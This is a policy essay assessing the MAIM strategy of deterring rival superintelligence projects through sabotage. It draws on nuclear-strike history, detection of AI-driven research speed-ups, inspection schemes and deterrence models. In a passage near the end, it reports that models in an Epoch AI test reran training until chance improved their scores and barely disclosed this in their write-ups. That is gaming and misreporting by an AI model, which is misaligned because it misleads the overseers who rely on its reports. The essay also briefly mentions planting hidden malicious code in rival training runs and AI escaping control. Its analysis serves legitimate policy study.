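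A preliminary American intelligence report put the delay at only a few months, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear chief tells AP Iran isn't actively enriching uranium*, and found that the bunker-busting bombs had collapsed the entrance to Fordow without destroying what lay underground. President Trump, by contrast, said that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A later estimate implied that the strikes, the heaviest attack anyone has made on a nuclear programme, added roughly six months. Before them, American agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it chose to, and afterwards in nine months to a year, according to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*.

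The figure is so low because destroying centrifuges does not affect the uranium Iran had already enriched. Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90% used in weapons and would then be enough for about ten bombs. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, believes a little over 200 kilograms of this was in tunnels at Isfahan and is probably still there, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026).

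The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, in part to stop it from getting a bomb. Two months later, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build one had not changed. The United States had mostly hit conventional forces, though Israel hit some nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant. The main remaining nuclear targets were uranium stores that American bombs probably couldn't reach, and American officials discussed sending in ground troops to seize the uranium at Isfahan. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, says that know-how can be destroyed even though knowledge can't be bombed. He thinks the estimates may leave out something important, because the killing of scientists has made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

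The American estimate of nine months to a year is for how quickly Iran could build a bomb if it tried. Judging the strikes by that estimate alone underrates them, because the programme has actually stood still for longer. Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) reports that Grossi told the UN Security Council on 27 October 2026, sixteen months after the first strikes, that the IAEA had seen no repair or rebuilding at any bombed site.

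But inspectors can't see very much. Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since June 2025, and they don't know the location of an enrichment plant that it declared the day before the bombing started (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). Iran is also doing more construction at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, than in any earlier year, according to Bermudez (2026, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*). Trump said in late November that the United States had seen no "real activity" there but would hit it if the strikes resumed (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*).

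### What studies of many attacks found

Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every attack on a nuclear facility they could find since 1941, along with cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but held back. Their study of whether such attacks succeed covers 16 of them between 1942 and 2007. The only two peacetime raids, on Osirak and al-Kibar, modestly delayed the targets' programmes. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. In German-occupied Norway, for example, the Allies needed several attacks on one heavy water plant. A commando raid failed in 1942, bombing set production back a few months in 1943, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying away the remaining stock.

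Sixteen cases are too few for much precision, and several involve the same site. Attackers also choose their targets, and the United States left China and North Korea alone partly because the military cost looked too high. The attacks that happened were therefore probably easier than the ones that didn't, which would make the average result overstate how well such attacks work.

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps used this record to predict that bombing Iran would not achieve much, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had the people to rebuild fairly quickly. The buried uranium and the plant that nobody can find support the first two points. The third looks too pessimistic so far, since Iran hasn't visibly rebuilt anything.

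*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, examined strikes and near-strikes between 1941 and 2000 and found little sign that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation held states back. States accepted serious consequences when they thought a particular country's bomb would threaten their security. This helps the case for MAIM, which needs rivals to be willing to act. But almost none of the countries that were attacked had nuclear weapons. The exception on Fuhrmann's list is Israel, where Iraq fired missiles at the Dimona reactor in 1991 without coming close. American officials discussed striking the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered striking China in 1969, but neither attack happened. The United States, China and Russia are all nuclear powers, so the record provides very little evidence about attacks between them.

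### Which lessons carry over to AI

Iran's uranium is the closest parallel in this record to a finished set of model weights. It took years to produce, and once it existed, destroying the machines that made it no longer removed the danger. Weights are harder to contain, because a developer can copy them to another country in an afternoon, while Iran has one stockpile that American intelligence can watch and that would be difficult to move unnoticed. An attack therefore has to come before training finishes. Destroying chips after that would leave the rival with the model, though it would still help by limiting how many copies the rival can run.

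Albright's point about scientists applies poorly to AI. A bomb programme depends on a fairly small number of people who know how to make a warhead work, while AI research is spread over thousands of people in competing companies who publish a good deal and change jobs often. During an intelligence recursion, the researchers would be AI systems, which the developer could restore from a backup.

Destroyed chips, like destroyed centrifuges, can be replaced if a country can make or buy more. Iran built its own centrifuges and replaced 1,000 of them in months, but Iraq could not replace its French reactor once France refused to help. Most countries are in Iraq's position with advanced AI chips, because most of the supply comes from Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. If they are right, a strike on a data centre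 would do lasting harm to a country that can't buy replacements and much less to one that can. A Chinese developer would have more trouble recovering than an American one, which could order new chips or borrow them from another company, so the threat is less mutual than the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) suggests.

Timing is a problem for the strategy. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the attacks that caused the most delay came long before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify in law. The strategy is meant above all to deter an intelligence recursion, which comes late, when the data centres are already running. An attacker that waited for it would, like the United States in 2025, hit a programme that had already produced most of what it needed, while one that struck years earlier would be bombing an ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja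 expect governments to come to see sabotage as self-defence as they grasp the danger. That may happen, although 80 years of worry about nuclear weapons haven't made governments comfortable with preventive strikes.

The fast pace of AI strengthens the case for the strategy. A bombing campaign that delays a weapon by six months achieves little if the target can wait years for its bomb, but the gap between American and Chinese AI is only a matter of months, and a delay of that length could erase it. If a recursion ran at ten times the normal speed, as in the strategy's own example, the victim of a six-month stoppage would lose five years of research at today's pace. Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that a recursion would need months to years to reach superintelligence, so a delay of months could equal much of that time or very little of it. But once the leader has stopped, the attacker may be ahead,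 and other states would then have reason to fear its project.

States also have to use a delay for something. Inspectors dismantled much of Iraq's programme after 1991, which the bombing alone had not done. Iran accepted limits and close inspection in the 2015 nuclear agreement, and went far beyond the limits only after the United States withdrew in 2018. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise want the threat of sabotage to hold for a few years, until states can agree on inspections of each other's data centres. In Iran the bombing has so far made inspection harder. Tehran says it will not let inspectors into the sites until the war has ended for good, and with China and Russia it demands credible guarantees against further attacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *American institute spots fortified underground Iranian facility under rapid construction* (2026, in Arabic). Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly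 answer that they are relying on the threat of an attack and hope never to see one, but Iran had lived under that threat for about two decades and by June 2025 had enough uranium for ten bombs.

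## Could a state tell in time that a rival had crossed the line?

A threat to disable an AI project needs a red line, a threshold that would bring a response if crossed. The state making the threat has to notice the crossing before the rival finishes training, because bombing the chips afterwards leaves the rival with its model. The rival also has to know roughly where the line is to be able to choose to stay behind it.

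*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out three requirements for such a line. A rival must have no way to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. Abecassis describes American policy on Taiwan in these terms. Washington is deliberately ambiguous about whether it would fight, but everyone would recognise a Chinese invasion if one began.

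A nuclear attack is easy to recognise because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a state can see the missiles coming and knows who launched them. AI development has no moment like a launch. A country would move towards superintelligence through a long series of better models, and it isn't clear which of them should lead China to act against the United States. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because each step is too small to justify an attack.

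### What outsiders can see

AI's physical infrastructure is fairly easy to watch at the moment. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and Barnett and Scher think this gives states a good view of each other's projects for now. Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, along with its cooling equipment and power lines. Large chip purchases show up in company accounts. States can also estimate roughly how many chips a data centre holds from its power supply. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws about 2 kilowatts, a one-gigawatt campus can power about 500,000.

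None of this shows an observer what the chips are doing. Chips used to answer customers' questions can also run AI systems that do research, and the building looks the same from above. Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, imagines the United States watching China stockpile high-end chips and concluding that China is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project and start a conflict. It could also make the opposite mistake and miss a powerful new kind of model until China had already used it to win.

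Arnold is most worried about progress in algorithms, which leaves little outward trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had developed with much less money and hardware than American companies were using. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to a Cipher Brief article that Arnold quotes. R1 came close to the leading American models but did not overtake them, so nobody had missed a bid for dominance. But American intelligence could be surprised in the same way if a Chinese company used better algorithms to pull ahead.

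Spies can learn more than satellites can, but Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, because American laboratories have poor security and an open society gives foreign agents more room. The United States can examine the many models that Chinese companies release openly, but it would struggle to get inside the companies. An agent checking on a rival's progress also looks much like one stealing its work, and a government that fears sabotage has a reason to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced than they are.

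Unreleased models are the largest gap in what outsiders can see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of its size. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Much of the evidence came from three internal models that finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the industry's usual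 name for an intelligence recursion.)

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Compute is what a foreign government can estimate best from outside, but it would have been a poor guide to this speed-up.

### Is the proposed red line a line or a slope?

Hendrycks and Khoja defend a red line against an intelligence recursion. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks describes this as thousands of AIs doing "fully automated AI research" and expects that a rival could discern and disrupt it. The word "fully" makes the line fairly clear in principle, because states could use AI to help human researchers but not to replace them.

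Tests suggest that AI can't yet replace human AI researchers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The testers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way of refining a trained model. They compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the testers allowed for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved nothing useful. Newer models that had apparently memorised the paper did better but still fell short of the human method.

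Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the work and rejected both results.

The laboratories' own figures nevertheless show steady growth in what AI agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models, and OpenAI says that people are still central. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems,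 according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This does not mean that Claude does most of the research, since people still decide what the code is for.

Figures like these show gradual change. Epoch AI has tried to measure it by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. A government could draw its line on a scale like this, but it would need to know what goes on inside a rival laboratory to assign the ratings.

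The slope might also get much steeper near the top. Suppose AI does its part of the research almost instantly, so the time taken depends only on the share *h* that people still do. Research then runs 1/*h* times as fast as it would without AI. It goes twice as fast if people do half of the work, ten times as fast if they do a tenth, and 100 times as fast if they do a hundredth.

Real research wouldn't follow the model closely, because experiments also have to wait for chips. But the model shows a weakness in the red line. The strategy's own example of a recursion speeds progress up tenfold, and in the model that happens while people are still doing a tenth of the work. METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's earlier risk report in May, saying it overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A rival that waited for full automation might therefore act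 too late, but to act sooner it would need to measure the speed of research inside a foreign company.

Even the company doing the research finds it hard to tell whether it has crossed the line. Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, and its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it plausible that the speed-up had passed double. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold.

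METR's later estimate of 1.9 is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If a company and a reviewer with access to its internal data can't be sure which side of a numerical threshold the company is on, a foreign intelligence service probably can't either.

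An intelligence service could also misread the information it collected. In a poll on Anthropic's chat system, employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A spy who read those messages without METR's analysis might report that recursive self-improvement had begun. Public statements could also be misread. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", but FutureSearch (2026) notes that the safety document for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. Both statements could be true, but a nervous government could choose to believe only one of them.

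### Would there be enough time?

Abecassis argues that a recursion might run too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. The step from acceptable use, such as AI that writes software by itself, to a decisive weapon could be very short. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections, a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, leaving plenty of time for an attack. No one has seen a recursion, so both sides are relying on forecasts.

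A state would have to detect a rival's recursion, decide what to do and get an attack ready before the recursion ended. METR's study, which took 11 weeks with internal data and about 15 staff interviews, is a useful comparison for the detection step. An intelligence service would be watching all the time instead of starting from nothing, but it would have much less access. At the tenfold speed in the strategy's example, 11 weeks would bring more than two years of ordinary progress. A recursion that lasted a year would still leave time for an attack after 11 weeks, but one that lasted three months would be almost over.

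A state could gain time by drawing the line earlier. Abecassis suggests drawing it at the production of advanced chips, or at the concentration of large amounts of compute in data centres. Both are much easier to detect than a recursion. But such lines would also forbid much ordinary business and delay the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. Hendrycks and Khoja want to leave room for acceptable uses, but accept that the line may have to move earlier if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence. Better monitoring would help states commit to lines with a wider margin.

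Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still restrain people. But they think a threat triggered by "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would be too vague to affect anyone's behaviour. They propose that governments clarify their lines through continual talks, and use mild sabotage to send a message if talks fail.

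The power grid is a weaker example than it looks, because a country can tell when someone has blacked out its cities, even though the generals were vague about how much damage would bring a response. With a recursion, a rival may not be able to tell whether it is happening at all. That ambiguity might still keep a cautious government well away from anything that resembles a recursion, but so far it hasn't restrained the companies. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Sabotage may not work well as a message either, because a developer can mistake a sabotaged training run for bad luck.

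Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their strategy. They are right that governments would spy on and misread each other anyway. But under the strategy, states would also prepare disabling attacks, and a misreading is more dangerous when a state has an attack ready.

### How could rivals see more?

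Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of a disabling attack to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and under this plan it could detect violations only after the threat had secured inspections. The state could threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis expects states to resist such blackmail and doubts that anyone could trust the resulting concessions without very close checking.

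Some American companies have started giving outsiders access for their own reasons. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed with the White House in September to voluntary controls and audits. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has access similar to an employee's. Such access matters for detecting a recursion, which would happen inside a company before it released anything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model miss risks from how the company uses it earlier.

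Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined details. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed details. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish.

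In a study of Anthropic's research speed, separate from the new arrangement, the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. This is a serious problem for any inspection in a race between states, because the evidence that would best reassure a rival would also help it most. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the laboratories aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly for this reason. Chinese officials would also have to trust an American organisation that Anthropic had chosen.

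Anthropic's chief executive wants a law to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes evaluators inside every frontier company and a "speed limit" on recursion. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using each much stronger model to help build the next one. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026, in Greek), Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, with an exemption for safety research. Congress has not passed anything like this.

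Amodei proposed the waiting period for American companies, but it would make a better red line than a recursion. An inspector with access to a company's records could compare the date a model finished training with the date it first worked on its successor. The rule would also limit the speed of a recursion, however capable the AI became. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations of models a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. Developers can improve a model a good deal after its main training, through better tools and further refinement, so the wait would have to cover those improvements as well.

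Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI to carry out inspections between rival states. The AI would read the code and commands running in a data centre and send out only a short, fixed message saying whether it had found forbidden work. In principle, this would answer McCandlish's worry. But the developer would need to be sure that the AI couldn't leak anything else, and the rival would need to be sure that the developer hadn't tampered with it. Both would also need some way of knowing that there was no second data centre the AI hadn't inspected. Checks on chip locations could help, but they wouldn't show what the chips were doing.

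Hendrycks and Khoja say that research since their paper gives an "early yet promising" picture of how such inspections could work. Arnold objects that the tools may not exist until AI has passed the critical thresholds. Current models would also need to become more reliable. In Epoch AI's experiment, both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up and Sol didn't mention it at all, so the testers had to check everything themselves.

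Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would let a government explain an alarming sign before its rival acted on it, though this would help only if the rival believed the explanation.

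## Would the threat deter a rival or provoke a war?

Suppose a government discovers a rival's attempt to build superintelligence while there is still time to stop it. The government has to decide whether an attack is worth the risk, and the rival has to decide whether to keep going despite the threat. Simple arithmetic shows what each decision depends on. The numbers are made up, and only their relative sizes matter.

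### Two calculations

The attacker compares what an attack would save with what it would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the attack stops the project, *q* the chance that the project would otherwise let the rival dominate, *L* the loss from being dominated, and *C* the expected cost of retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose *L* is 100 and *C* is 5, which could represent a one-in-twenty chance of a war as bad as being dominated. If the attack has a 30% chance of working, it makes sense once *q* passes 5/30, or about 17%, so a government could have reason to attack even if it thinks its rival probably won't dominate it.

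The racing state's calculation is different. Suppose it values domination at 100 and stopping at 0, and a successful attack destroys only its project. Racing then gives it a 70% chance of gaining 100, and at worst leaves it where it would have been if it had stopped, minus the money spent, which is small compared with the prize. To make stopping the better choice, the attacker has to add some punishment *D* to the loss of the project. If the attacker imposes *D* only when the attack works, racing is worth 70 − 0.3*D*, so *D* has to exceed about 233, which means the punishment must be more than twice as bad as domination is good.

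| Chance that the attack works | Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of domination exceeds | Extra punishment needed to make the rival stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 233 |
| 50% | 10% | 100 |
| 70% | 7% | 43 |
| 90% | 6% | 11 |

A more reliable attack deters a rival much better, but it also makes a government willing to attack over a smaller danger. An unreliable attack creates the worst combination, because one government is willing to attack over a one-in-six danger and its rival would rather risk the attack than stop its AI project.

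### Is the loss of the project enough to deter?

Shortly after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that threatening to destroy a state's AI programme gives it little reason to halt development. The state would lose the programme whether it halted or a rival destroyed it.

Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion from deterrence theory. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, and Abecassis doubts that it would set the project back much, since developers can return to a saved copy of the model. A delay is a weak threat to a state that believes it is racing for permanent security. To deter more strongly, the attacker would also have to threaten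 punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Theorists often consider punishment more likely than denial to lead to escalation.

Deterrence takes a larger punishment if stopping lets the other side win. If a state that stops has an even chance of being dominated, and counts that as a loss of 100, then stopping is worth −50, and so is losing the project to an attack. Racing is worth 55 before any punishment, so the punishment has to exceed 350 to deter it, instead of 233.

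Real governments might be more cautious than this. Abecassis points out that risk-averse leaders could give up a project that was likely to fail or start a war, even if the expected gain favoured continuing. But fear and ambition can also make leaders bolder. A government might let private companies press on because it feared that stepping in would make it lose the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it can't stop a determined state. By starting with mild sabotage and escalating, the attacker would show the rival how alarmed it was and how far it would go. It would save its worst threats for the riskiest work, such as an intelligence recursion, which would push the rival towards safer methods. The rival would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival fortified the project and refused to talk, other states would know it was hostile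 and could justify harsher measures. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe any state that expected this response would pursue dominance whatever the consequences.

This answers Rehman and colleagues by adding the prospect of punishment to the loss of the project. It also implies that losing the project may not be enough to deter a rival, so the strategy has to rely on the more dangerous steps on the escalation ladder. The rival also has to read each step as the attacker intended. Swaine (2026), who helped organise a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams, reports in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* that the Americans thought they were signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

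### Would a state dare to carry out the threat?

Whether to attack depends heavily on the cost of retaliation. If *C* rises from 5 to 30, an attack with a 30% chance of working isn't worthwhile even for a government that is certain its rival would otherwise dominate it. A nuclear-armed state can therefore protect its AI project by making retaliation look likely enough.

Wildeford and Delaney think the risk of escalation is the biggest problem with the threat. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would run that risk if it hacked an American data centre, and a greater risk if it fired a missile at one. Its leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar statements by American generals as evidence that a vague threat can deter.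 If it can, the American threats also deter sabotage of American AI projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by arguing that the threat doesn't depend on anyone being able to trace the attack. An untraceable attack makes retaliation less likely. But the attacks that are easiest to hide are also the easiest for a developer to undo. Suppose a rival's domination would be a loss of 100. Covert sabotage has a 10% chance of stopping the project and an expected loss of 1, while a missile strike has a 70% chance and an expected loss of 40. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the chance of domination exceeds 10%, and the missile strike only if it exceeds 57%. A government that put the chance at 20% would choose sabotage, which would fail to stop the project nine times out of ten.

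Delaney lists what China might do, in a rough order that escalates steeply: cyberattacks, covert damage (for example, paying American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables), frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers, conventional missiles and nuclear weapons. Several nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the United States and might set AI back by years. Delaney doubts that American defences could intercept every warhead. But such an attack would hit hospitals and water systems as well as data centres, and Washington would almost certainly treat it as the start of a nuclear war.

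Delaney also suggests that China could take the much cheaper route of planting hidden malicious code in American training runs, or just claiming that it had. If Washington then couldn't trust its own models with military work, it would find it harder to turn a lead in AI into dominance.

The United States might also think that China was bluffing, because Beijing has a history of issuing "final warnings" followed by little action. Even if American leaders believed the threat and would benefit from a settlement, they might refuse to back down because opponents could accuse them of giving in to blackmail. If the two countries were already at war over Taiwan, an attack on data centres in the United States would seem a smaller step.

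The threat could also encourage haste. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to prevent the attack. On that view, the safest response to a threat of sabotage is to develop AI faster and more secretly, which is the behaviour the strategy is meant to prevent.

### How much of nuclear deterrence carries over?

No nuclear power has destroyed another's weapons programme, and many people credit mutual assured destruction with keeping the peace between them. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made this deterrence work and judge that, for AI, four are missing and three are uncertain.

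| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A launch | Missing: progress comes in many small steps |
| A visible threat | A state can see missiles coming | Missing: projects can hide, and outsiders can't easily judge a model's abilities |
| A known attacker | A state knows who fired | Missing: AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Retaliation survives a first strike | Very likely | Uncertain: nobody knows what advanced AI attacks could disable |
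| Retaliation succeeds | Very likely | Uncertain: sabotage may fail, and the developer can rebuild or move |
| Weapons stay under control | Warheads don't launch themselves | Uncertain: an AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Yes | Missing: governments don't yet operate on these principles |

Hendrycks and Khoja say that this comparison applies the wrong test. Because MAIM relies on prevention instead of retaliation, the threat doesn't require a force that can survive a first strike or the ability to identify a culprit. They add that nuclear deterrence has worked even though its assumptions have not fully held in several ways.

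The reply deals fairly well with the conditions about surviving a first strike and identifying the attacker. It doesn't help with red lines or visibility, which matter even more for prevention because a government has to judge a project before it has done any harm. It also doesn't help with the chance that an attack succeeds, the *p* in both calculations. The lack of shared understanding may be the most damaging of the seven, since a threat can't restrain a government that has never understood it.

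Mazarr argues that MAIM would be unstable because it reverses the logic of the nuclear peace, making a first strike the normal way to enforce the rules. Rehman and colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories so intensely that it could easily misread them. The calculation shows how serious such mistakes could be. If a government attacks a project when it sees a one-in-six chance of domination, then by its own estimate there is a five-in-six chance that the project would never have led to domination.

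Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race creates this danger and the strategy is only meant to manage it. A state that expects a rival to dominate it will think about attacking, with or without a theory of deterrence. They suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. An escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections would at least give frightened governments other options to try before war. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the phrase fits a bid for total dominance better than an attempt to stop one.

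Much of this disagreement is about what governments would do without a deterrence strategy. If they would attack rival AI projects anyway, rules and warnings can only make the attacks milder and rarer. If they wouldn't, a strategy that leads them to see a rival's data centres as a threat to their survival, and to prepare to destroy those centres, could make war more likely.

### What do formal models and war games suggest?

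In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash built a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive attacks. They applied it to three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match humans at a wide variety of tasks. They concluded that war was unlikely, though an attack seemed more likely from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

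This suggests that critics may exaggerate the danger of war, but also that MAIM relies on the threat of the less likely kind of attack, one by the state that is behind. One possible reason is that a state that already had AGI might expect a weaker response, which would lower *C* in the attacker's calculation, while the state that was behind would face a rival at full strength. The findings are judgements based on a framework, because there are no cases to count.

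In a RAND report's model of the race to AGI, each country decides whether to speed up development by weighing the advantage of being first against dangers such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers. RAND's newsletter compared the result to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

A simple version shows how this happens. Suppose the winner of a race gains 100, the loser loses 100, and each country has an even chance of winning if both race. Any race also brings a risk of catastrophe, with an expected loss of *K* for each country. The table gives the result for one country.

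| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −100 − *K* |
| Country races | 100 − *K* | −*K* |

If the rival races, racing leaves a country 100 better off than holding back, however large *K* is, because the catastrophe would hit the country either way. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when *K* is below 100. With *K* at 60, both countries race and each can expect to lose 60, although neither would lose anything if both held back. With *K* at 150, a country that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same, but a country that doesn't will still race.

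The "suicide region" model, published in December 2025, supports this point with a more elaborate game where the players also choose when to act. Because a catastrophe would harm everyone, that harm cancels out of each player's decision, and competition drives them to deploy AGI early even when they should expect to end up worse off. A threat of catastrophe therefore can't stop a race, however much both sides fear it, unless something changes what each side expects the other to do.

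Sabotage had discouraging results in a series of games that Root (2026) analyzed for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Mutual sabotage was the dominant outcome, and pre-emptive strikes made the situation less stable. Cooperation became possible when Root added risks that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse or loss of control.

People playing governments in tabletop exercises often behave in much the same way. Abecassis reports that the United States and China have commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret while both carried on more slowly. Abecassis had not seen an exercise in which spying, cyberwar or even missiles stopped AI development, but acknowledges that the sample is limited. This outcome is neither deterrence nor open war, and it would do the least to make AI safer, because both sides would keep racing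 with sabotaged projects.

In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, teams play governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and the game's developers say this has become a growing concern. RAND has run exercises in which participants advise a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. In one, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

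RAND's newest game, Breakwater, is about attacks on a rival's AI. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the questions it is designed to answer, including when competitors would resort to cyberattacks or military force, and how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take. RAND presents its conclusions so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. Games like this can show how a crisis might develop, but not how likely an attack is, because the players don't have to live with the consequences.

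### How do Washington and Beijing see the danger?

All of these results depend on what governments believe, and in 2026 neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to believe that it is about to be dominated. Mazarr says that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model, and open models can win China influence abroad. Delaney says that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, American progress could take them by surprise.

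In the attacker's calculation, both governments probably put *q* too low to justify an attack. This may help explain why nobody has publicly reported sabotage of an AI project. We can therefore infer little from the absence of reported sabotage about how either government would behave if it became frightened.

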